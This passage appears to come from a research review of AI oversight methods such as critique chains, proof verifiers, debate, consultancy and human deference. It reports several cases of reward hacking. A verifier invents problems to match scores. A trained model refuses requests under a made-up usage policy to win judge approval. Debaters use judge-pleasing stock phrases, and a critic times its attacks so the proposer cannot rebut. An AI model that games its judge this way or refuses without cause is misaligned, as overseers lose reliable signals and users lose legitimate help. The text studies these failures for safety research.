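When both inputs were wrong, the models almost never found the right answer. The prompts may be partly responsible. The instructions for human annotators allowed them to disagree with both answers, but the prompt for the model critics told them to identify which person's answer was correct, which implies that one of the two was.

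The paper's more favourable tables cover only questions that the model's first answers got right some of the time, but less than 70% of the time. On these questions, Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA rises from 24.7% for answers to 40.0% for C1 critiques. This selection can create a gain by itself, because it removes most of the cases in which both inputs are right, where a critic can only do harm, and keeps those in which both are wrong, where it can only help. If Gemma's C1 rates applied to all questions and the two answers were independent, the critic would raise accuracy by about 5 points on questions where 20% of answers are right, but lower it by about 25 points where 80% are right.

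The selected questions still allow a comparison between methods that cost the same. Each figure below uses seven pieces of writing.

| Questions | Gemma: vote of 7 answers | Gemma: vote of 5 critiques | Gemma: one C3 | Qwen: vote of 7 answers | Qwen: vote of 5 critiques | Qwen: one C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.9% | 25.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| GPQA | 16.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 19.6% | 23.5% | 24.3% |
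| TruthfulQA | 22.6% | 39.4% | 37.3% | 22.4% | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| BoolQ | 28.8% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 20.4% | 24.5% | 28.2% |

C3 beat the vote among answers every time, but the way the questions were selected handicapped that vote. If a model is usually wrong on a question, taking the majority of seven answers makes a wrong result more likely. On BoolQ, where every question is yes or no, random guessing would have scored higher than every method in the table. The vote among five critiques is a fairer comparison, and C3 beat it in all five cases with Qwen but only two of five with Gemma. Most of the margins were about 2 points or less. C3 also beat the naive vote in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 5.4 points, so the top-level judges did slightly more than count votes.

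These models are small and date from 2024. Wen and colleagues suggest training models to identify the decisive errors, and later work did this, mostly on mathematical proofs.

### Checking one objection at a time

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest later evidence for the hypothesis in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. AI systems produce more candidate proofs than mathematicians can read, and most of these proofs are wrong. The researchers want a filter that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while losing very few correct ones.

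The OSVerify method splits criticism between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller parts of it, which produces many false alarms. The validator, a second-level critic, receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The validator repeats each check 16 times, and the filter rejects the proof if the validator confirms any single error often enough.

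To compare the difficulty of judging whole proofs and judging proposed errors, the team had gpt-oss-120b do both on research-level problems. They measured how well its scores separated good items from bad using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. These figures come from different collections of items, and some false alarms may be very easy to dismiss, so verdicts on the same proofs are better evidence. The next table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones.

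| Problems | Vote of 16 judgments | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

With gpt-5-mini in place of gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify also beat voting on all three sets, though by only 3 points on Hard2Verify.

The effect on the experts' workload depends on how rare good proofs are. If p is the share of candidates that are right, r the share of wrong ones rejected and f the share of right ones rejected, then

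proofs read per right proof kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

If one candidate proof in ten is correct and f is 5%, the Putnam figures imply that an expert reads 6.8 proofs for each correct one after voting, compared with 3.8 after OSVerify.

On the research-level problems, Nie and colleagues also compared OSVerify with voting at equal numbers of tokens. OSVerify did better at every budget, so its advantage there doesn't come only from making many more model calls than a vote of 16. Extra votes soon stopped helping, because they only measured the judge's existing opinion more precisely.

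The trained validator's Putnam figure needs more caution because the right solutions in that set are official ones, while the wrong ones come from AI models. The validator trained partly on Putnam material, so it may have learned to recognise who wrote a solution as well as whether an error is real. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the right and the wrong solutions, training did not improve the validator. The team attributes this to the untrained validator already catching nearly everything the proposer found there.

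With more advanced models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify found another error in an earlier version of a separate paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. People and 12 rounds of AI review had missed that error.

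### Better critiques without better verdicts

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching an expert's score. They found that the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and listing made-up problems.

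They therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that get high ratings without being better.

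A critique with true reasons is useful for oversight even if the verdict is the same, because a person can check it and an author can act on it. Shao and colleagues also used second-level critique to label new training data. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a low score counted only if most meta-verifications confirmed the problems reported. They found that checking a reported problem was easier than finding one, as Wen and colleagues had predicted. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

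*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also used a meta-verifier's ratings to train a proof verifier. The finished system accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Its score reflects both the training and the eight checks, so it doesn't isolate the value of the meta-verifier.

Voting did better than self-critique in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), which compared several ways of having one model label each step of 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In one, the model checked a solution, criticised its own check and merged the two. In another, it checked the solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The team trained a smaller model on each set of labels and tested how well it found the first error in new solutions.

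| Source of the labels | F1, verdicts only | F1, verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote of 16 on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote of 16 on the overall verdict, then a critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Every method improved on a single check. Self-critique without a vote improved the least, by 1.9 points, but it takes three steps, while the vote takes 16 full checks. The second and third rows give a fairer comparison, because in both the critique was added to the same vote. The critique raised the result by 0.3 points in one case and lowered it by 1.3 in the other.

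Rahman et al. and Nie et al. gave their second-level critics different tasks. The self-critic in *ScalePRM* had to look for anything wrong with a complete check, including errors the check had missed, while the OSVerify validator received one specific claim. Second-level critique seems to help most when the first level has reduced the question to something small enough to test. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), argues more generally that because models share many biases, stacking them mostly tests whether judgments are consistent, not whether they are true.

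### How a chain differs from a debate

Wen and colleagues did not run a debate, so their results cannot show whether debate or a critique chain helps a judge more. The main structural difference, as they describe it, is that debate is zero-sum, whereas the judge in a critique chain may reject both inputs or accept a conclusion that both share.

Any level of a critique chain can introduce a new answer, which matters most when both existing answers are wrong. A debate between two assigned answers avoids this problem because the experimenter makes sure one of them is right, but nobody can do this in real use. A critique chain copes better in principle, but the models hardly ever managed to introduce a new answer.

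As with the collaborative critics of code and logic puzzles, the drawback of this freedom is that no one in the chain has a reason to disagree, as a debater would. If two critics endorse the same mistake, the C2 judge receives a unanimous recommendation. Whoever wrote the answer also cannot reply to a critique, as each side can in a debate, so a right answer that receives a bad critique depends on the next judge to recognize that the critique is wrong.

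Both protocols are meant to narrow a large question to a small one. In the 2018 example about counting primes, each reply halves the disputed range until the judge can check a single number. In Wen and colleagues' chain, however, the critics write independently and may raise unrelated points, so nothing forces the dispute to shrink. OSVerify narrows the question by handing over one claimed error at a time, but the proof's author cannot respond.

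### Whether more rounds help

With prompted models, longer debates have mostly not produced better verdicts, even though the theory behind debate relies on repeated replies.

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their model judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge beyond two rounds, possibly because longer transcripts were harder for a weak judge to follow. Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. A judge needs time to extract missing evidence from a lone consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate can supply it in the opening statement.

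The debaters also used the extra rounds poorly. In debates that human judges got wrong, the honest side often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of producing new ones. The human judges still valued the later rounds. In a survey of 16 of them, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The team did not measure human accuracy after each round, so it is unknown whether the judges were right about this. The human debates of Michael and colleagues give their view some support, since a third of the wrong verdicts there came from judges who stopped too soon.

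Kenton and colleagues (2024) cut debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant difference in accuracy. They suggest that judges can answer the story questions from the opening statements, which the debaters write without seeing each other's case. If so, these questions hardly test how well debaters expose each other's errors, which is supposed to be debate's main strength. But cutting rounds also made no significant difference on the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, where exposing errors is all a debater can do.

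Elasky and colleagues examined the effect of rebuttal most closely. Their judges ruled once after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening statement, and again after a full debate in which the proposer and critic answered each other. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. The critic's opening statement therefore accounted for the whole improvement over consultancy.

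These critics' mistakes help explain why. They usually endorsed a wrong solution and seldom invented objections, and the rules did not let them change position later. A rebuttal can correct a false objection, but when the proposer and critic are both wrong, a second round only lets them agree again. OSVerify has the opposite balance, with a proposer that raises many false objections for a second level to correct.

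Rebuttals changed how judges worked in the two pairings where debate failed. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge checked the arguments for itself 16% of the time after the openings and 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 25% and 53%. Neither judge became measurably more accurate, perhaps because the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions.

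*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a small benefit from a few more rounds of debate on a different kind of question, whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe. The debaters were copies of a small model, Qwen3-14B. The paper measured accuracy with kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Rounds of debate | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
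| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

The first round brought about three-quarters of the total improvement. The differences among three, four and five rounds are too small to show that long debates do harm, but they give no reason to run them. Whether a reply is unsafe can depend on context and interpretation, so a second exchange may have more to clarify there than when the question is whether a program passes its tests.

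Further rounds can do harm when the judges take part in the discussion. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of model judges who saw one another's verdicts and then voted again. In a panel of six, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 55% to 95% after one round and to 99% after three. Accuracy barely changed in the main experiment, so the wrong decisions became unanimous too. Split votes had been a sign that a decision needed checking, and one round removed most of them.

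About 80% of the jump also occurred when judges reconsidered without seeing the others' views, and showing them only the others' verdicts, without any arguments, accounted for most of the rest, so persuasion was not the main cause. This was a discussion among judges rather than a debate in front of one, but the result is relevant to any protocol that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Anyone using disagreement to decide which cases need a human reviewer should record the votes before the judges confer.

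The models in all these experiments had not been trained to debate one another. Kenton and colleagues thought their null result was a slightly bad sign for debate as a training method, but that the result might change if models learned to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier claims. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped during training when the judge was weak.

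## Prior beliefs and deference in human and model judges

In the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges knew nothing about the story and began nearly undecided. People who judge a claim about vaccines usually have an opinion already, and people who check a chatbot's answer may expect it to be right. In either case, they can reach a verdict before hearing any arguments. Accuracy after a debate therefore means little unless it is compared with the judges' accuracy beforehand.

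Which judges change their minds also matters. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer and 70 end with it. Under one protocol, 15 judges correct a mistake and 5 give up a right answer. Under another, 30 do the first and 20 do the second. Both protocols raise accuracy by 10 points, but the second misleads a third of the judges who started with the right answer.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues measured judges' initial beliefs with a separate condition in which judges answered the questions directly. Two later studies with human judges instead asked each person for a verdict before and after the exchange. This shows which judges changed their minds, but people may be slower to abandon an answer they have just committed to.

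### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used judges with opposing views, choosing 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges ruled on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it scientific sources to cite. Sessions had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

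The researchers kept 448 sessions of each protocol. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63% | 56% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 69% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59% | 64% | 25% | 49% |

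Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The paper's headline figure, a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. About half of that gap is there because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did, but fewer people gave up right answers after debate.

Across both groups, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. The debate judges started about 2 points higher, so comparing gains reduces debate's advantage from 10 points to about 8.

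Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges agreed with the consultant's side in 50% of sessions beforehand and 73% afterwards. They switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued against a wrong answer and 51% of the time when it argued against a right one. Judges were therefore more likely to switch when the consultant was right, but more of them started with a right answer than a wrong one, which offset at least some of the benefit.

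It is less certain that mainstream judges benefit more than sceptics from debate over consultancy, because the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person. The sceptics also started almost as accurate as the others, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to how well they judged particular claims.

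A judge's initial confidence in an answer seemed to matter more. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Judges remained overconfident under both protocols. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so only the debate judges did better, and only slightly.

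The October 2025 version of the paper adds people judging claims about climate change and uses a stronger form of consultancy as the baseline. The researchers screened 1,000 candidates for the climate change work. Any difference between the two topics in debate's lead over consultancy could come from the change in consultant as well as the change in subject.

### Judges who know little about the subject

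Carro and colleagues had judges rule on statements about little-known science. They recruited people so that about half of each group started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

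The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would mean 15 more right answers after debate and two fewer after consultancy.

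The debate group happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which makes its gain look more impressive than its final score. If the debates had only confused people into guessing again at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. With 92 people, the final 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly better than chance. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The experiment is encouraging for debate but doesn't firmly establish that people judge better after a debate than after a consultancy.

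Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. Carro and colleagues suggest people learned something about the topic that carried over to the new question, but the increase was not statistically significant either.

People who had read a debate on the statement they were judging were more accurate when they were confident. They were right in 61.3% of all verdicts, but in 74.0% of those they gave with at least 75% confidence. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but that would leave many questions undecided.

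Model judges started from a very different position. Without any instructions about what to believe, most already knew the answers.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
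| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 7 points, whereas the human judges could have gained almost 59. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 points and the human judges gained 16, but GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its errors (37%, compared with 28%). Strong judges therefore gain few points because they have little room to improve. This doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 did worse. Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

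To imitate biased judges, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time with a true belief and 13.1% with a false one. Debate raised the first figure to 93.4% and lowered the second to 8.1%, so it strengthened whichever belief the model had been given. The average over both groups hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, so someone looking only at the average could conclude that debate had no effect.

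Debate's effect on judges instructed to hold a false belief varied between models. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 was the only model that debate significantly helped when there was no instructed belief, so a benefit under neutral instructions does not show that debate will correct a judge that starts out biased.

### Several judges instead of one

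If judges have different biases, combining their verdicts might cancel out some of those biases. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping the human verdicts and taking a majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from before to after the debates were significant (p = 0.028), and the final scores were the highest of any human protocol in the study.

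Most of this improvement came from the debates, after which the individual voters were already right 61.3% of the time. Majority voting added only about 1 point to that, and weighting added about 4. Voting also lowered the starting score, because individuals were right only about 47% of the time before the debates.

Letting people discuss a debate did not clearly make them more accurate. In groups with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When people instead discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

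Model panels gave a similar result when every member was a copy of Sonnet 4. The researchers gave some members a true general belief and the others a false one, with one group larger by a single member. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Members in the minority changed their answer much more often than those in the majority, whichever side was right. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered members with a true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered members with a false belief adopted it 8.6% of the time.

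Panels of seven drawn from several models did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and outnumbered members in these panels moved towards the truth more often than away from it. The mixed panels also received varied demographic descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the descriptions caused the improvement. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any of the voting or discussion rules.

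### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have an opinion about the model that answered it. Recchia and colleagues suspected that such opinions partly explained a 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly (p = 0.013), and they were most accurate when they sent none. A second set of conversations with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the others. If careful questioning had exposed the assistant's mistakes, longer conversations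 might have led to better answers.

This strategy can beat both the person and the model without any checking. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of all questions regardless of what the person knows, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Someone who knows 30% of the answers and otherwise defers to a model that is right 70% of the time scores 79%. That is 9 points above the model, about the size of the gain Bowman and colleagues reported. In every 100 questions, this person accepts 21 of the model's 30 mistakes and catches the other nine only because they already know the answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. There is no gain on questions beyond the person's knowledge, which are the ones where people most need a method of oversight.

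The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People also tend to talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also doesn't cover all of the 2022 study. On the questions about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

### When research makes people trust a wrong answer

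Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants probably couldn't answer themselves. In the first, people who only chatted with a model got 69% right, while people who first read its arguments for both answers got 73% right. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%.

People had much more time in the second experiment, in which 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, or roughly 16 hours in total. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

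The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the other group 74% (p = 0.19). Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would again have scored 75%. The list made people slightly less accurate in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

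People were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

This reasoning is not foolish in a single case. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and research exposes 40% of its mistakes. Someone who finds no mistake should become 83% confident, because

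0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.83

But across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall. Four people in ten would find the mistake and drop to zero, and the other six would rise to 83%, giving an average of 50%. Recchia and colleagues instead observed a rise, which supports their diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Confidence might also have risen if people had started out trusting GPT-4 less than its record deserved. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants did not ignore the truth entirely.

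Making people more sceptical of a model can lead them to reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones. When a model is right 75% of the time, a protocol that makes people reject 10% of its right answers must also make them reject 30% of its wrong ones to keep overall accuracy the same. When the model is right 90% of the time, the protocol must make them reject 90% of its wrong answers. This helps explain how showing people arguments for both answers could improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong without a significant overall benefit. As models improve, deference also does better on overall accuracy, although it catches none of the models' remaining mistakes.

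Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published protocol that had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a frontier model. They tested only simple forms of help, so their experiments don't show whether a debate over several rounds could beat open consultancy.

Hiding the model's answer may not prevent deference, since judges can often guess it. A judge deciding whether a capable system is safe, for example, will expect the system to claim that it is, and may be inclined to believe it before seeing any evidence.

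### Model judges as substitutes for people

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to test protocols on models first. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* offers the closest comparison of human and model judges, because both judged the same COVID-19 claims. Some of the GPT-4o judges received a persona with the age, politics and pandemic beliefs of a human participant.

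| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| Human participants | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Models without personas were almost exactly as accurate as people, and every kind of judge did better after debate than after consultancy. The models' results could therefore be used to predict which of the two protocols would work better for people on these claims.

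They were a poorer guide to individual verdicts. After debates, GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding a persona that described the human judge did not increase agreement after debates, where it was 66.1%, but did increase it after consultancy. The personas also made the model 7 to 8 points more accurate than the participants. The researchers see this as a reason to use such judges for oversight, but it also suggests that the model was not reproducing the participants' mistakes.

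The results from Carro and colleagues give reason not to generalise from the COVID-19 claims. On little-known science, debate helped people and GPT-5.2 but not most of the other models, so a researcher who had tested only Sonnet 4 would have predicted the wrong direction of the effect for people. One likely reason for the difference is that the models started with much higher accuracy than people. Instructing a model to hold a false belief does not solve this problem, because the model may follow its instructions more rigidly than a person holds an opinion.

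For training, the judge's particular mistakes matter more than its average accuracy. Two judges who are both right 70% of the time can reward different falsehoods, so a test with one would not reveal which falsehoods a model could learn to get past the other.

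## Training models against the judge

A judge who catches most of a prompted model's mistakes can still do badly once the model is trained on the judge's verdicts, because this training reinforces whichever mistakes the judge accepts.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 29% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong but use a trick that always convinces the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the ordinary mistakes, so its accuracy is 86%. On average, a right answer gets a reward of 0.9, an ordinary mistake 0.2 and the trick 1.0. Early in training, the model improves because it mostly replaces ordinary mistakes with right answers. But the trick gets slightly more reward than a right answer, so with enough training the model uses it every time and ends up with full reward and no right answers. The trick would barely affect the results of a test before training,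 because it appears in only one answer out of 100.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for training. They taught small judges to imitate the ratings of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' ratings. Two of the judges, one that rated immediately and one that reasoned first, matched the larger model about equally well on a fixed test, with agreement scores of 0.88 and 0.86 out of 1. But a model trained on the judge that rated immediately got higher and higher ratings from that judge and lower ones from gpt-oss-120b.

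A model trained on the second judge got high ratings from both judges by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that prohibited them, and then declaring its own refusal appropriate. This small Llama model also outscored Gemini 2.5 on a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. A separate, stronger judge can therefore miss reward hacking that an answer key would reveal.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

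In late 2023, Anthropic reported on training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of the model each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Each copy's reward was the log of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge gave one answer a probability of 80%, its defender received log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the opponent received −1.4.

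At first, the team trained only the debaters, which learned stock phrases that the judge favored. When defending a wrong answer, for example, they would begin by saying that the right one might seem correct at first glance. The problem went away when the team also trained the judge to predict the right answers.

Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%. The debate judge's accuracy at each step is averaged over debaters from different stages of training, so the improvement came from training the judge. The debaters became more persuasive, but this had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

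Training a judge this way requires knowing the correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most need oversight. Anthropic suggested training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training only the debaters on a new task.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which was first fine-tuned on human verdicts from the story debates of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The fine-tuning made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right. The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which learned from transcripts of earlier debates before practising against itself.

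At each turn in practice, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. In the usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns only which of two outputs is better. The researchers also used the size of the difference. If r₁ and r₂ are the judge's average confidence after each speech, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

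P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where γ was 7 for debate. If the two speeches lead to 70% and 50% confidence, P is 80%. If they lead to 52% and 50%, P is 53%, so a near-tie teaches the model very little.

After training, the debaters won 67% of debates against versions of themselves from other stages of training, up from 31%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although the debaters earned no reward for making it more accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted about 50% of their answers, compared with 36% before, but its accuracy did not improve.

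After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. The researchers also tested the speeches on GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters' success with the training judge correlated strongly with their success with GPT-4o (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Consultants had apparently learned partly what worked on the training judge in particular. The comparison is not fully independent, because OpenAI made both judges and they may share weaknesses.

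Both projects assigned the models their answers, so training could improve the judge's verdicts but could not teach a model to choose better answers. Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk that debate had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal is to make the models themselves more accurate.

### Selecting solutions without training

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to estimate how training would change a proposer that chooses its own answers. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These roughly 52,500 texts cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score.

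With such a large pool, the team could calculate what best-of-n would pick for different values of n. If k is a solution's rank by score, with 50 for the highest, the chance of picking it is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

The solution that the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Increasing n therefore works like more training, because it shifts the proposer towards solutions that the judge scores highly. The team used the same method to shift the critic towards critiques that lowered the score, then measured how often the selected solutions were correct.

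The main experiment had only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong. Ten were programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the rest were ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic prevented this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI but made results worse on the proofs. Extra thinking tokens for the proposer did not account for debate's benefit on the programming problems or ARC-AGI, but they worked better than debate on the proofs.

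Making the critic more persuasive had almost no effect on accuracy. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that sampling more critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores could be averaged. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on code with a rebuttal.

A critique can persuade the judge even when it contains a mistake. In one example, Sonnet had to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with N arms, each M points long, starting from the centre. Its formula matched the sample case but was wrong in general. For two arms of one point each, it gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more on average. One critic tested this case but also got 6, so it found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic correctly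 said the formula failed but miscalculated the answer as 4. The judge missed this error, and its estimate fell to zero.

Best-of-N can select an answer that tricks the judge on one question, but it doesn't make the model more likely to use the same trick on other questions. Reinforcement learning does, so these results probably understate how quickly a model could learn to exploit the judge.

### Better answers from a worse judge

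Another team did use reinforcement learning with proposers that chose their own answers. In July 2026, it reported training Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the team trained one proposer without a critic and another using the answer key.

Every version made the proposer more accurate on new questions. The proposers trained with debate did better than the one trained without a critic, but not as well as the one trained on the answer key. The judge rejected more and more correct answers as training went on. The critic had learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution looked correct and then condemn it in the final turn, when the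 proposer could no longer reply.

A proposer can learn from a judge who rejects most of its correct answers, as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. The training method compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same question, so a critic who lowers every reward equally has no effect on what the proposer learns. Arcadia Alignment makes the more general point that judges need only be informative on average.

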